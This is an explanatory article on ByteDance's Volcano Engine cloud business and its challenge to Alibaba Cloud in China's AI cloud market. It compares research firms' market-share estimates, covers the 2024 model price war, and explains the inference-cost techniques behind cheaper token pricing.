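# ByteDance's Volcano Engine and its challenge to Alibaba Cloud in China

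## What did the Financial Times report, and what is Volcano Engine?

Volcano Engine is the cloud-computing business of ByteDance, the Beijing company that owns TikTok. It rents out computers, software tools and AI models to companies in China, where its largest rival is Alibaba Cloud. A sister business, BytePlus, sells to customers abroad.

On 20 January 2026 the *Financial Times* published an article by Eleanor Olcott under the headline "TikTok owner ByteDance targets Alibaba with AI-led cloud drive". Olcott reported that Volcano Engine had become China's second-largest provider of AI infrastructure and software, behind Alibaba. In its subheading, which the AI newsletter Ben's Bites reproduced, the newspaper credited "deep discounts, vast data and bespoke AI agents". (An AI agent is software in which a model plans steps and uses tools to finish a task.)

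### Who stands behind each claim

The ranking comes from IDC, a market-research firm. According to IDC figures in *ByteDance targets Alibaba with aggressive AI cloud expansion* (Gülen, 2026), ByteDance took nearly 13% of the revenue from AI cloud services in China in the first half of 2025, or $390 million, and Alibaba took 23%. AI cloud services are, roughly, the computing power, development platforms and models that a provider rents out for AI work. ByteDance's share of all cloud services was only about 3%.

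Those numbers imply a market of about $3 billion for the six months, with Alibaba's share worth about $690 million. Saifutdinova, who summarised the article for the news site Oninvest, took the $390 million for the size of the whole market. That would leave ByteDance with about $50 million, and it is hard to reconcile with the newspaper's own phrase, "multibillion-dollar enterprise market". The figures were also more than six months old when the article appeared, and IDC's method is only one way to measure the market. KrASIA's *Who leads China's AI cloud race?* points out that Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu can each claim the lead on some measure.

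Olcott relied on unnamed ByteDance staff, customers and competitors for the claims about the larger sales force and the discounts. Gülen's summary gives no headcount or percentage, so it doesn't show how much the sales force grew or how large the discounts were. The three groups gave similar accounts despite having different interests, which makes the claims somewhat more credible. A competitor who loses a contract has good reason to blame the other side's prices, while a customer who is still negotiating might prefer not to discuss them.

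The same people said ByteDance was pitching products that draw on its data and computing infrastructure, including custom agents that run on its own models. The main product is HiAgent, a platform on which companies build and run agents. MEXC's *ByteDance targets Alibaba cloud dominance with AI bet* (2026) attributes the account of HiAgent's place in the sales effort to staff and potential customers. Olcott also reported that ByteDance had budgeted 85 billion yuan (about $12 billion) for AI processors in 2026.

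Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, thought ByteDance could become "one of the dominant players" as demand for AI grows, citing its data, stock of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), aggressive pricing and ties to popular consumer apps. Edison Lee, who heads research on Chinese technology at the investment bank Jefferies, was less optimistic. Lee granted that ByteDance had the software and hardware to gain share, but said it lacked deep knowledge of particular industries and experience serving corporate customers. Lee also said it was taking share from Tencent and Huawei rather than from Alibaba.

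The companies in this contest come from quite different trades:

- Alibaba, an e-commerce group, owns China's largest cloud business and makes the Qwen family of AI models; it has committed 380 billion yuan over three years to AI and cloud infrastructure, according to Caixin (2025).
- Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and has said that it will put its own needs for GPUs ahead of expanding its cloud for outside customers.
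- Huawei makes telecoms equipment and the Ascend line of AI chips, and in the year before the article it scaled back its AI cloud plans in order to sell those chips directly.
- Baidu runs a search engine and sells AI cloud services alongside its own language models.

Tencent's and Huawei's shares of the AI cloud market fell slightly in the first half of 2025, according to IDC. Some of ByteDance's gain may therefore have come from competitors having other uses for their chips, rather than from its own sales efforts.

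The Financial Times article contains no confirmation from ByteDance of the hiring, the discounts or the revenue. Saifutdinova writes that the company did not respond to the newspaper, while Ramesh writes in a summary for *The American Bazaar* that it declined to comment. Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, also would not give a revenue figure in an interview that Cheng published later in 2026, *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices, will decide the MaaS race*.

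Other reporting gives some support to the general direction. That same winter, Osawa and Liu, reporters at the technology publication *The Information*, wrote that ByteDance's fast-growing cloud business had used its AI services to challenge Alibaba.

### How a cloud business earns money

A cloud provider builds data centres, fills them with servers and charges other companies to use them. Customers avoid buying machines that they may need for only part of the day. The provider pays for the machines whether or not anyone is using them, so it earns most when they are busy. Its gross margin is what remains of its revenue after the direct cost of providing the service. Tan says that Volcano Engine has always wanted "scale with gross margin", meaning a margin first and then growth.

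Providers sell at three layers, and they differ in how much of the work they leave to the customer.

Infrastructure as a service is the bottom layer. The customer rents servers, storage and network capacity, usually by time or volume, and installs and runs its own software on them.

In the next layer up, platform as a service, the provider also runs the databases and development tools that the customer uses to build its software. Alibaba Cloud's products of this kind include AnalyticDB, a database that can supply a model with a company's own documents, and PAI, a platform for developing AI systems. Forrester describes both.

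Model as a service, or MaaS, is the newest layer. The customer's software sends a request to an AI model in the provider's data centre and gets an answer back. The customer does not have to own chips or know how to train a model. Alibaba sells its Qwen models this way. ByteDance does the same with Doubao, its main family of language models, and Seedance, its family of video generators.

Providers usually charge for models by the token, a small unit of text, image or video. In text, a token is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Providers bill for both the tokens that go into the model and the tokens that come out. In May 2024, ByteDance announced a price of 0.0008 yuan per thousand tokens for Doubao, which Fortune (2024) reported as part of a wider price war. At that rate, a million tokens cost 0.8 yuan, and a provider would have to sell 1.25 trillion tokens to take in a million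 yuan. Prices have changed since, but the example shows why people in this business talk in trillions of tokens, and why a large token count may not bring in much revenue.

A carmaker, for example, might buy all three layers. At the infrastructure layer, it might rent storage and servers to hold data from its cars and train its driving software. At the platform layer, it might use the provider's databases and development tools to build the app owners use to unlock and charge their cars. At the model layer, when a driver asks the dashboard to find a restaurant, the car can send the request to a language model, and the carmaker pays for the tokens.

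The carmaker doesn't have to buy all of this from one supplier, and the market figures suggest that different suppliers are strong in different parts of it. In the first half of 2026, Alibaba had 45.1% of the Chinese market for public cloud infrastructure for the car industry, while Volcano Engine had 45% of the market for AI cockpits, the systems that let people talk to their cars. These IDC figures appear in *阿里云与火山重分汽车云*, from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, which puts the infrastructure market at 8.34 billion yuan and the cockpit market at 0.71 billion. Alibaba's share was therefore worth about 3.8 billion yuan and Volcano Engine's about 0.3 billion. The cockpit market is so new that IDC had never before tracked it separately, according to Gasgoo's *ByteDance Adds New Revenue Stream! Volcano Engine Tops AI Cockpit Rankings* (2026).

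If its models are what set ByteDance apart, it could in principle sell only those and leave servers and databases to others. At the end of 2024, Tan was asked why the company should build a cloud at all if selling access to models makes money. He rejected the premise, saying that traditional cloud services will become part of AI cloud, with agents directing them. He also expects models to help retain customers. When early cloud companies sold only servers, customers could leave easily, but leaving became hard once they relied on many products at the same time. Tan thinks models will be similarly hard to replace once companies build them into their security and production systems. He has a commercial interest in that prediction, and he concedes that a customer who uses a model only to write code faster can still switch to a better one quite easily.

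### A late start

Volcano Engine grew out of technology that ByteDance built for its own apps. It was originally called Byte Cloud. In February 2020 ByteDance opened it to a small public test and gave it its present name, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance To Launch Cloud Service Volcano Engine*. The terms of service named Beijing Feishu Technology, the company behind ByteDance's workplace software, as the developer. KrASIA's *What is ByteDance's new enterprise product Volcano Engine all about?* puts the launch in late June 2020, which probably marks the end of the test.

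Alibaba had by then been in the cloud business for more than ten years. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter *Interconnected*, described ByteDance in 2021 as the newest entrant to a crowded but still growing market. According to Caixin (2026), Volcano Engine became one of ByteDance's six main business units later that year, alongside TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, and each unit's head reported directly to the chief executive, Liang Rubo.

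Volcano Engine offered something close to a full range of services only after that promotion. In December 2021 it introduced 78 services, from basic computing to video delivery, data tools and AI. *ByteDance launches cloud computing targeting V2X field* (Gabriella, 2021) lists them by category. Pandaily described the products as ByteDance's internal technology sold to outsiders. The company said at the time that it would sign up 1,000 partners within three years and help 100,000 customers digitise their operations.

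Tan Dai was already general manager then. In the 2026 interview, he treats Volcano Engine's late start as almost irrelevant. Asked whether it still wants the existing cloud market, he compares that to making a big push into desktop search in 2012, the year ByteDance was founded. ByteDance bet on phones instead. Tan says traditional cloud may be worth $100 billion both now and in the future, while AI cloud may be worth $1 trillion.

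Volcano Engine has 3% of the old market, so it has an obvious motive to call that market the past, and Tan gives no source for the trillion figure. But the company's priorities did change in line with his claim. Two years earlier, its goal was a larger share of the cloud market. By 2026 it was focused on AI cloud, and above all on becoming the top seller of models.

### ByteDance's main business, and the record of Lark

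ByteDance can be patient with Volcano Engine because most of its money comes from elsewhere. It had revenue of about $50 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to MEXC, which traces the figure to numbers shown to investors. Most of it came from advertising and sales on consumer products: TikTok, Douyin, the video editor CapCut and the news app Toutiao. IDC attributes $390 million to ByteDance's AI cloud services, the second-largest AI cloud business in China. That works out at $195 million a quarter, or about 0.4% of ByteDance's quarterly revenue. The periods do not match exactly, and IDC's figure leaves out Volcano Engine's other revenue, but AI cloud services were still a very small part of ByteDance's business.

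AI has affected ByteDance's costs far more than its revenue. The company's net profit fell by more than 70% in 2025, mainly because of its spending on AI, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance 2025 profit plunges over 70% as AI spending surges* (2026). Revenue grew by roughly 20% in China and nearly 50% abroad that year, so the consumer business was not failing. A second source of income would still make the company less dependent on advertising, and Gülen adds that growth in AI could support a stock-market listing.

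ByteDance had tried to sell to companies before. In 2018 it launched Lark, called Feishu in China, a workplace suite that combines chat, documents, storage and video calls. Lark's annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) passed $100 million in 2022 and $200 million in 2023, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance's Lark Announces Organizational Adjustments and Layoff to Enhance Efficiency*. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Lark Expects ARR to Jump 50% to Over USD300 Million* (2024) reported that in September 2024 Lark's chief executive, Xie Xin, expected more than $300 million for that year and said losses were shrinking.

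This would be a respectable record for a start-up, but Lark employed several thousand people to earn its $200 million, which is less than ByteDance took in during half a day in late 2025. In March 2024 Lark told its staff of layoffs in a memo that gave no number, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Unit Feishu to Lay Off Staff in Effort to Boost Efficiency* (2024). Pandaily reported that the reorganisation affected over a thousand people. The figures support Olcott's article, which counted Lark among the earlier ventures that had not grown into large businesses. They also lend some support to Edison Lee's doubt about ByteDance's experience with corporate customers. But IDC estimated that Volcano Engine earned more from AI cloud services in six months than Lark expected to earn in all of 2024.

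In July 2026 ByteDance split up Lark, moving its product team into the team behind the Doubao chatbot and its marketing, sales and customer-service staff into Volcano Engine's, as Caixin's *Tech Brief (July 31)* (2026) reported. Tan Dai took charge of the combined sales organisation, according to 李 (2026), *字节跳动调整AI业务组织 整合飞书、豆包与火山引擎To B能力*, in the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*. A month earlier, at a Volcano Engine conference, Liang Rubo had said that selling access to models was becoming one of ByteDance's basic businesses.

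## Was Volcano Engine really second to Alibaba?

Volcano Engine was probably second to Alibaba in China's AI cloud market in 2025. The research firms IDC and Omdia estimated that it was second, while Frost & Sullivan put it third, behind Alibaba and Baidu. The three firms disagree much more about the size of Alibaba's lead, and IDC's and Omdia's figures conflict on whether that lead grew or shrank during the year.

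### Checking the $390 million

IDC put ByteDance's AI cloud revenue at $390 million in the first half of 2025, nearly 13% of the market. Saifutdinova took the $390 million for the size of the whole market, while Cryptonomist's *Volcano Engine drives ByteDance cloud expansion in China's AI infrastructure race* (2026) and Gülen both gave it as ByteDance's own revenue. All three were summarising the same *Financial Times* article, so the agreement between two of them doesn't show which reading is right.

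Division does better. If ByteDance earned the $390 million itself, and this was 13% of the market, then the market was worth

$390 million ÷ 0.13 = $3.0 billion,

or about 21.6 billion yuan at 7.2 yuan to the dollar. If $390 million was the whole market, it came to only 2.8 billion yuan. Omdia's estimate for the same six months was 22.3 billion yuan, as GMT8Press (2025) reported. That is within about 3% of the first answer and eight times the second.

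IDC's other reports support the same conclusion. According to Stock News' *IDC*, a summary of one of them, Chinese customers spent 19.87 billion yuan in those six months on AI infrastructure as a service, which mostly means rented chips for training and running models. 环球网's *IDC:大模型市场爆发,百度智能云在AI大模型解决方案市场份额占16.6%* gives IDC's figure for model as a service, 1.29 billion yuan. The two add up to 21.16 billion yuan, or $2.9 billion, which is close to IDC's AI cloud total, though IDC may not have calculated that total in exactly this way. A market of $390 million would be a seventh of what customers spent on AI infrastructure alone, so the $390 million must be ByteDance's own revenue.

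The same sum also shows that about 94% of the money went on computing power and only 6% on access to models. IDC gave Volcano Engine 37.5% of model sales in that half-year, according to AIX财经's *一份报告、两个第一，阿里云和火山引擎在争什么？* (2026). That would be roughly 0.5 billion yuan of its 2.8 billion. So most of the revenue that put it second probably came from renting out chips, rather than from the models and custom agents that the newspaper emphasised.

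### The estimates for 2025

The three firms published their full-year figures well after the newspaper's article. Omdia's appeared in July 2026 in an Alibaba Cloud post carried in 新浪网's *中国AI云市场阿里云占比38.1%稳居第一！* (2026). Frost & Sullivan released its report the same month, and IT168's *沙利文全栈AI云服务报告* (2026) summarised it. IDC followed on 30 September, and the Chinese financial daily *Securities Times* (证券时报) gives its figures in *IDC：2025年中国AI云市场规模达到684亿元*. Frost & Sullivan has since added figures for the first half of 2026, which 金融界's *机构：阿里云占中国全栈AI云服务市场份额42%* (2026) reports.

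| Firm | Period | Market, billion yuan | Alibaba | Volcano Engine | Volcano Engine's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | First half of 2025 | about 21.6 (implied) | 23% | nearly 13% | 2 |
| Omdia | First half of 2025 | 22.3 | 35.8% | 14.8% | 2 |
| IDC | All of 2025 | 68.4 | 29.7% | 14.7% | 2 |
| Omdia | All of 2025 | 56.7 | 38.1% | 20.4% | 2 |
| Frost & Sullivan | All of 2025 | 59.6 | 40.1% | 13.4% | 3 |
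| Frost & Sullivan | First half of 2026 | 58.1 | 42% | under 21% | 2 |

The last share is an upper limit. 金融界 says only that Alibaba had more than twice the share of second-placed Volcano Engine. Alibaba had 42%, so Volcano Engine had less than 21%.

For the first half of 2025, IDC and Omdia agree closely on the size of the market and fairly closely on Volcano Engine's revenue, which was about 2.8 billion yuan by IDC's figures and 3.3 billion by Omdia's. They differ much more on Alibaba, whose share was 23%, or 5 billion yuan, according to IDC and 35.8%, or 8 billion, according to Omdia. Volcano Engine was therefore more than half Alibaba's size by IDC's figures but about two-fifths by Omdia's, mostly because the two firms counted Alibaba's revenue differently.

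Over the full year Baidu becomes the difficult case. IDC gives it 8.2% of 68.4 billion yuan, or 5.6 billion. Frost & Sullivan gives it 16.6% of a smaller market, or 9.9 billion. Volcano Engine moves the other way, from 10.1 billion yuan at IDC to 8 billion at Frost & Sullivan. Neither difference alone would have changed the order. Baidu comes second only because Frost & Sullivan has both a higher figure for Baidu and a lower one for Volcano Engine. (Omdia is the most generous to Volcano Engine, at 11.6 billion.)

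### What each firm counts

IDC defines the AI cloud market as cloud infrastructure and platform services that support large AI models throughout their life cycle, from training them to running them, according to 钛媒体's *机构：2025年中国AI云市场规模达684亿元*. IDC separately counts "AI large-model solutions", projects where a supplier adapts models to one customer's needs. That market was worth 3.07 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, and Baidu had 16.6% of it, according to 环球网.

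Omdia splits the market it measures into AI infrastructure as a service and MaaS-MPS, which covers access to models and related services. Alibaba came first in both in 2025, according to 新浪网.

Frost & Sullivan measures what it calls full-stack AI cloud services. It adds up AI revenue at the infrastructure, platform and model layers, and ranks specialist AI companies alongside general cloud providers. Its fourth place for 2025 went to SenseTime, a company best known for image recognition, with 7.1%. This broader scope could explain Baidu's position. KrASIA notes that Baidu prefers to measure itself by revenue from packaged and industry-specific AI products. If Frost & Sullivan counts some of that work as platform or model revenue while IDC counts it as solutions, Baidu would rank higher in one list than in the other. This is a guess, since neither firm has published a reconciliation, but it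 fits the numbers better than a 4 billion yuan error by one of them.

*AI Cloud Market* (Su, 2025), Omdia's report on the first half of 2025, seems to be a standing product rather than a study made for one client, since Omdia lists it among its regular research and lets only subscribers read the whole text. But Alibaba promoted the results heavily, and the full-year figures reached the public through Alibaba's own post. IDC's AI cloud numbers come from a tracker that it regularly updates and sells, and Alibaba and Volcano Engine both quote IDC when its figures suit them.

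Frost & Sullivan's position is less clear. IT168 does not say who, if anyone, commissioned the 2025 report, but much of what it relays from the report is praise for Alibaba's chips, newest Qwen models, inference platform and even its new product website. This much promotion is a reason to treat the ranking with some caution, but not to dismiss it. Omdia's estimate of Alibaba's share is only two points lower, and the placing that matters most here, Baidu ahead of Volcano Engine, has no obvious benefit for Alibaba.

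### Did the gap widen or narrow?

IDC's two sets of figures make it possible to work out the second half of 2025, which IDC's published summary does not give separately. The method is to subtract the first half's revenue from the full year's, and divide by what remains of the market:

- Market: 68.4 − 21.6 = 46.8 billion yuan
- Volcano Engine: (10.05 − 2.81) ÷ 46.8 = about 15.5%
- Alibaba: (20.31 − 4.97) ÷ 46.8 = about 33%

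On these numbers, both companies gained share, but Alibaba gained far more. Its lead grew from 10 percentage points in the first half to about 17 in the second.

IDC probably changed what it was counting. Its total for the first half of 2025 was the lowest of the three firms'. (Frost & Sullivan's growth rate of 123.8% for the first half of 2026 implies a total of 26 billion yuan for the first half of 2025.) For the full year, IDC's total was the highest, by almost 9 billion yuan. If IDC had counted the same things both times, the market would have had to more than double from the first half of the year to the second, while Omdia's figures show growth of about 54%.

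The components of IDC's totals are inconsistent too. IDC put AI infrastructure at 48.67 billion yuan for 2025, which leaves 19.7 billion of its AI cloud total for everything else. Model sales are too small to account for that remainder. They came to 1.29 billion in the first half of 2025, so they would have had to exceed 18 billion in the second, yet IDC recorded only 10.63 billion for the first half of 2026, even after a year of very rapid growth. The full-year total must therefore include something, most likely platform software, that the first-half total left out or counted more narrowly. IDC has also revised the model figures. Its growth rate for the first half of 2026, as AIX财经 reports it, implies about 1.07 billion yuan for the first half of 2025 rather than the 1.29 billion it announced at the time.

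If the new material is platform software, a business in which Alibaba has a long head start, Alibaba's share could have risen by several percentage points even if no customers switched providers. The implied figures for the second half are therefore weak evidence.

Omdia's figures are better suited to the comparison, because Alibaba's post presents the 35.8% and the 38.1% as a continuous series. Volcano Engine's share went from 14.8% in the first half to 20.4% for the year. The same subtraction gives about 24% for the second half, against just under 40% for Alibaba, so Alibaba's lead shrank from 21 percentage points to less than 16. Alibaba's share still rose, so Volcano Engine was taking share from other suppliers, as Edison Lee of Jefferies told the newspaper. Even on these figures, Alibaba's lead in money grew a little, from 4.7 billion yuan in the first half to 5.4 billion in the second,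 because the whole market was expanding so quickly.

By Frost & Sullivan's figures, Alibaba led by 26.7 percentage points in 2025 and by at least 21 in the first half of 2026. The lead narrowed if Volcano Engine's share in the first half of 2026 was above 15.3%, but 金融界 does not give the exact share. It probably was, since Volcano Engine had 13.4% in 2025 and has since overtaken Baidu. Alibaba took in about 24.4 billion yuan from AI cloud services in those six months, more than the 23.9 billion it took in during all of 2025.

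IDC's figures show the gap widening, but the basis for them probably changed. Omdia's figures, which show it narrowing, are better evidence because their basis seems to have stayed the same. They are still one firm's estimate of revenue that ByteDance, a private company, does not publish.

### The rest of the cloud

Second place in AI cloud would not make ByteDance second in cloud computing as a whole, where IDC put its share at only about 3% in the first half of 2025. The whole public cloud market was worth $25.01 billion in that period, including $14.01 billion for infrastructure and $4.74 billion for platforms, according to IDC's *2025H1 China Public Cloud Services Market Tracker* (2025). Most of the rest is subscription software that companies use over the internet.

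Three per cent of the full $25 billion is $750 million. If the newspaper's 3% refers only to infrastructure and platforms, the figure is about $560 million. AI services therefore supplied between half and 70% of Volcano Engine's cloud revenue, compared with 12% to 16% for the Chinese market as a whole. Without AI revenue, ByteDance's share of the remaining, conventional cloud market falls to between 1% and 2%. These numbers are rough, because a rounded 3% could be anything from 2.5% to 3.5% and because IDC's AI figures include some computing power that providers install on customers' premises, but they still show that Volcano Engine relied far more on AI than the market as a whole did.

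Alibaba's position is the reverse. Omdia's *Mainland China's cloud infrastructure market accelerates to 24% growth in Q3 2025* (2026) valued mainland China's market for cloud infrastructure services at $13.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. This category includes platforms and rented physical servers but not subscription software. Alibaba had 36% of the market, more than Huawei and Tencent combined, as AIX财经 notes. That is about $4.8 billion in three months, some twelve times IDC's estimate of ByteDance's AI cloud revenue for the previous six months.

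The market is still growing, whatever Tan Dai may think of its future. IDC reports that public cloud spending in China passed 200 billion yuan in the second half of 2025, the first time it had done so in a half-year, and that growth in infrastructure recovered to 20%. IDC attributes much of that growth to demand for AI. The old market and the new one are becoming harder to separate, which may be one reason the research firms divide them differently.

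### Two first places at the airport

Before the newspaper called Volcano Engine number two, the company had spent part of the autumn advertising itself as effectively number one.

Omdia's report on the first half of 2025, published on 8 or 9 September that year, put Alibaba first with 35.8%. On 19 September IDC published a different ranking, of large-model services on public clouds. Volcano Engine came first with 49%, followed by Alibaba with 27% and Baidu with 17%, as Yicai Global (2025) reported. Alibaba Cloud then held its annual Apsara Conference in Hangzhou, its home city. According to KrASIA, visitors who arrived through the airport or the East railway station passed large Volcano Engine advertisements claiming 46.4% of China's public-cloud market for large models. KrASIA observes that the wording avoided any superlative. China has about ten large cloud providers, so a share that large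 already suggested first place.

The 46.4% on the posters is lower than the 49.2% that Caixin Global (2025) gives as IDC's exact figure for the first half, so the posters probably carried a number from an earlier IDC report. Alibaba and Volcano Engine also advertised at airports in Beijing and Shanghai, each with its own first place and its own research firm. (In *阿里云与火山重分汽车云*, an article on the news site 凤凰网, 象先志 dates the airport contest to before the Spring Festival of 2026. Either the campaign ran on into the winter or the writer misremembered.)

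Both claims were accurate, but Alibaba was counting revenue from every layer, including rented chips, while Volcano Engine was counting only tokens processed by models on public clouds. IDC's total for the half-year was 536.7 trillion tokens. It included other companies' models running on Volcano Engine's platform, but not ByteDance's own use of Doubao in Douyin or in the Doubao chatbot. Volcano Engine's 49.2% share works out at about 1.5 trillion tokens a day, whereas ByteDance was reporting daily Doubao use of more than 16.4 trillion. Even if use grew quickly during those months, most of ByteDance's figure must have come from outside the business that IDC was ranking.

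Volcano Engine led by a wide margin in tokens, which customers used heavily but which were also very cheap. KrASIA estimated that the whole half-year's supply was worth 500 to 600 million yuan, though at the price it cites, 0.0005 yuan per thousand tokens, it would be worth only about 270 million. IDC's revenue figure for model services was higher, at 1.29 billion yuan, but even that is less than 6% of the market in which Alibaba was claiming first place.

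Alibaba objected to the measure on other grounds. It said counting calls on public clouds was like seeing the tip of an iceberg, because many companies download its open-weight Qwen models and run them on their own servers, where no outside researcher can count the tokens. The count also leaves out customers who rent chips from a cloud provider and install an open-weight model themselves.

There is decent evidence that the hidden part is large. IDC and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, surveyed 250 organisations and estimated that by February 2026 Chinese companies had built enough computing power of their own to process more than 70 trillion tokens a day. Frost & Sullivan put the country's total daily use in 2026 at more than 140 trillion. The first figure measures capacity rather than use, and the survey doesn't show how much of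 that capacity runs Qwen. Still, a ranking that excludes everything run on companies' own machines can't show whose models Chinese companies use most.

However, the objection gives little support to Alibaba's own measure. A company that downloads Qwen for free and runs it on its own machines pays Alibaba nothing for that use, so the revenue figures also leave it out. Alibaba ranked first because of its broad, long-established business in renting out computing power, and the popularity of its models was a separate argument.

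Alibaba also wanted researchers to distinguish between providers that sell their own models and those that resell other people's. Frost & Sullivan published such a ranking the same month, based on daily calls to each company's own models. Qwen came first with 17.7%, followed by Doubao with 14.1% and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI start-up, with 10.3%. Baidu said it had won the most large-model contracts, by number and by value. In October 2026 Alibaba and Volcano Engine each announced another first place on the same afternoon, this time using figures from the same IDC report on model sales.

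## How could Volcano Engine charge less than its rivals?

Volcano Engine could charge less than its competitors because ByteDance runs AI models on a very large scale, and because low prices cost it little in 2024, when companies were buying few tokens. The price difference was never as large as Volcano Engine advertised. In May 2024 it announced a price 99.3% below the industry average, but competitors cut their own prices within a week. By 2025 customers were probably paying Volcano Engine between a sixth and two-fifths less per token than they paid other providers, and by late 2026 some of Alibaba's models were cheaper.

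### The price war of May 2024

Volcano Engine launched the Doubao models for companies on 15 May 2024. Tan Dai said the main model would cost 0.0008 yuan per thousand tokens, 99.3% less than the industry average, as Lv reported in *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Starts Price War in China's Enterprise LLMs Sector* (2024).

A discount of 99.3% leaves 0.7% of the original price. Since Doubao cost 0.8 yuan per million tokens, the industry price must have been about

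0.8 yuan ÷ 0.007 = 114 yuan per million tokens.

Volcano Engine used a slightly higher number in its own comparison. According to Pandaily's *ByteDance Released DouBao Large Model*, similar models generally cost 0.12 yuan per thousand tokens. That is 120 yuan per million, or 150 times Doubao's price.

The offer was less generous than it sounded, because 0.0008 yuan was the lowest price available and applied to prompts, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Enters AI Arena with Doubao, Offering Ultra-Low Cost and Versatile Applications* (2024). Providers usually charge several times more for the tokens a model generates. When Doubao 1.6 came out in June 2025, it still cost 0.8 yuan per million input tokens for short prompts, but 8 yuan per million output tokens, according to 周 (2025).

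Alibaba responded on 21 May by cutting the prices of some Qwen models by up to 97%. Hours later Baidu made two of its smaller models, Ernie Speed and Ernie Light, free for all business users. The next day iFlytek, which has its own chatbot, cut its price to 0.21 yuan per 10,000 input tokens, as Lim reported in *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (2024). That is 21 yuan per million tokens, 26 times Doubao's price.

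Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Bet Big on AI to Boost Cloud Business* (2024) described the model price cuts as a way to stimulate growth in the companies' cloud businesses, which faced growing competition from China's telecoms operators. A customer who comes for a cheap model may also rent servers and storage.

In August 2024, the research firm Gartner predicted in *中国大语言模型启动价格战,推动人工智能加速上云* that the price cuts would have very little short-term effect on companies, partly because companies were still at an early stage of adopting large language models. It expected them to move their AI work from their own machines to the cloud only gradually, as prices kept falling.

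### What it costs to answer a prompt

Most of a provider's direct cost of running a model for a customer is time on expensive chips. The model works in two stages, prefill and decode.

In prefill, the model processes all the tokens in the prompt at once, so the chip's arithmetic units stay busy. For each token, the model computes intermediate results, called keys and values, which it needs whenever it refers back to that token.

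In decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that training produced) from memory, along with the keys and values of all the earlier tokens. The chip spends most of its time moving data while its arithmetic units are idle, which is the main reason output costs more than input.

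The key-value cache stores those intermediate results while the model writes. Suppose a customer sends a prompt of 1,000 tokens and the answer is 500 tokens long. Without the cache, the model would process 1,000 tokens to produce the first token of the answer, 1,001 to produce the second, and so on up to 1,499, for a total of about 625,000. With the cache, the model processes each token once, or about 1,500 in total. However, the cache grows with every token and takes up memory that the chip could use for other requests.

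If both stages share a machine, they interfere with each other. A long new prompt can hold up the answers the machine is already generating, and users see the text stall. A provider can instead run prefill on one group of machines and decode on another, which engineers call prefill-decode disaggregation. It can then choose chips with fast arithmetic for the first group and chips with fast memory for the second. The prefill machines compute the keys and values and send them over the network to the decode machines, which write the answer.

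In *How ByteDance's Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China's MaaS market*, Cheng attributes the company's 2024 price cuts mainly to disaggregation and the key-value cache, and writes that it was relatively early in using both on a large scale. The article is sympathetic to Volcano Engine, and Cheng probably gives the cache too much credit. Storing keys and values during an answer was already standard practice, so competitors were making the same saving. Disaggregation was newer and more difficult, so it is the more plausible source of an advantage.

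### Reusing the same prompt

The cache can save much more if the provider keeps it after the answer is finished, because many requests begin with the same text. A shop's customer-service bot, for example, might send the same instructions and product manual with every question. The provider can store the keys and values for that text and reuse them for the next customer's question. This is usually called prompt caching or context caching.

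If the shared text is 9,000 tokens long, each question adds 1,000 more, and the bot answers 1,000 questions, the model has to process 10 million input tokens without reuse. With reuse, it processes the shared text only once, which cuts the total to 1,009,000 tokens and the prefill work by about 90%. Decode takes as much work as before, because the model still uses the shared text while it generates each answer.

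Providers pass part of the saving on to customers. Doubao 2.1 Pro, which Volcano Engine released in June 2026, costs 6 yuan per million input tokens but only 1.2 yuan when the tokens are already cached, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型2.1 Pro发布* (2026). Alibaba charges 10 yuan per million input tokens for its flagship, Qwen4-Max. Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* sets the price of a cache hit at 10% of the input price, which would be 1 yuan, but a customer who deliberately creates a cache pays 125% of the normal price to store tokens in it.

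The bot's input would therefore cost about 60 yuan on Doubao without caching and 17 yuan with it. On Qwen4-Max, if the model supports caching on those terms, the bill would fall from 100 yuan to 19. Caching shrinks Volcano Engine's advantage from 40% to about 12%, and if more than about 95% of the input came from the cache, Alibaba would be cheaper. (There can also be a small charge for storage. xairouter's *Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro*, a reseller's listing for an earlier model, gives 0.017 yuan per million tokens per hour.)

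Caching also explains a much lower price that Volcano Engine advertised for Doubao 2.1 Pro. In *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线*, 张 gives the blended cost of coding and agent work as 1.96 yuan per million tokens, less than a third of the input price. The average can be that low only if at least 84% of all tokens come from the cache. A mix of 89% cached input, 10% new input and 1% output gives almost exactly 1.96 yuan. That mix is plausible for an agent that resends the same long history to the model at every step, but a customer who asks unrelated questions and wants long answers would pay many times more per token.

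### Why volume lowers the cost

The largest saving from volume comes from serving many customers at once. A machine that costs 90 yuan an hour and produces 50 tokens a second for one user would produce 180,000 tokens an hour, so a million tokens would cost 500 yuan. But once the chip has fetched the model's parameters, it can use them for many answers at the same time. If the machine served 50 users, each at the same speed, it would produce 9 million tokens an hour, and a million tokens would cost 10 yuan. Real machines slow down somewhat as they take on more users, and the users' caches eventually fill the memory, but the saving is still very large.

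A provider gets this saving only if enough requests arrive at all times to keep its machines full. Small providers must either make customers wait or run their machines half-empty. Disaggregation makes this harder for them because they have to keep two groups of machines busy rather than one. Cheng points out that at low volumes, the cost of running complicated caching and scheduling systems can cancel out the savings in computing power.

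Engineering work also saves more money at a larger scale. Tan compared raising utilization by one percentage point on 10,000 servers with doing the same on a million, where the return is 100 times larger. If a server costs 100,000 yuan a year to run, the improvement saves 10 million yuan a year on 10,000 servers and 1 billion on a million. An engineering team that costs 50 million yuan a year would lose money for the smaller company but earn back its cost 20 times over for the larger one.

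ByteDance's own apps, which accounted for most of Doubao's use in the first half of 2025, are a big reason Volcano Engine can charge less. ByteDance needs efficient inference for those apps anyway, and Volcano Engine can sell it to other companies without paying for all the research again.

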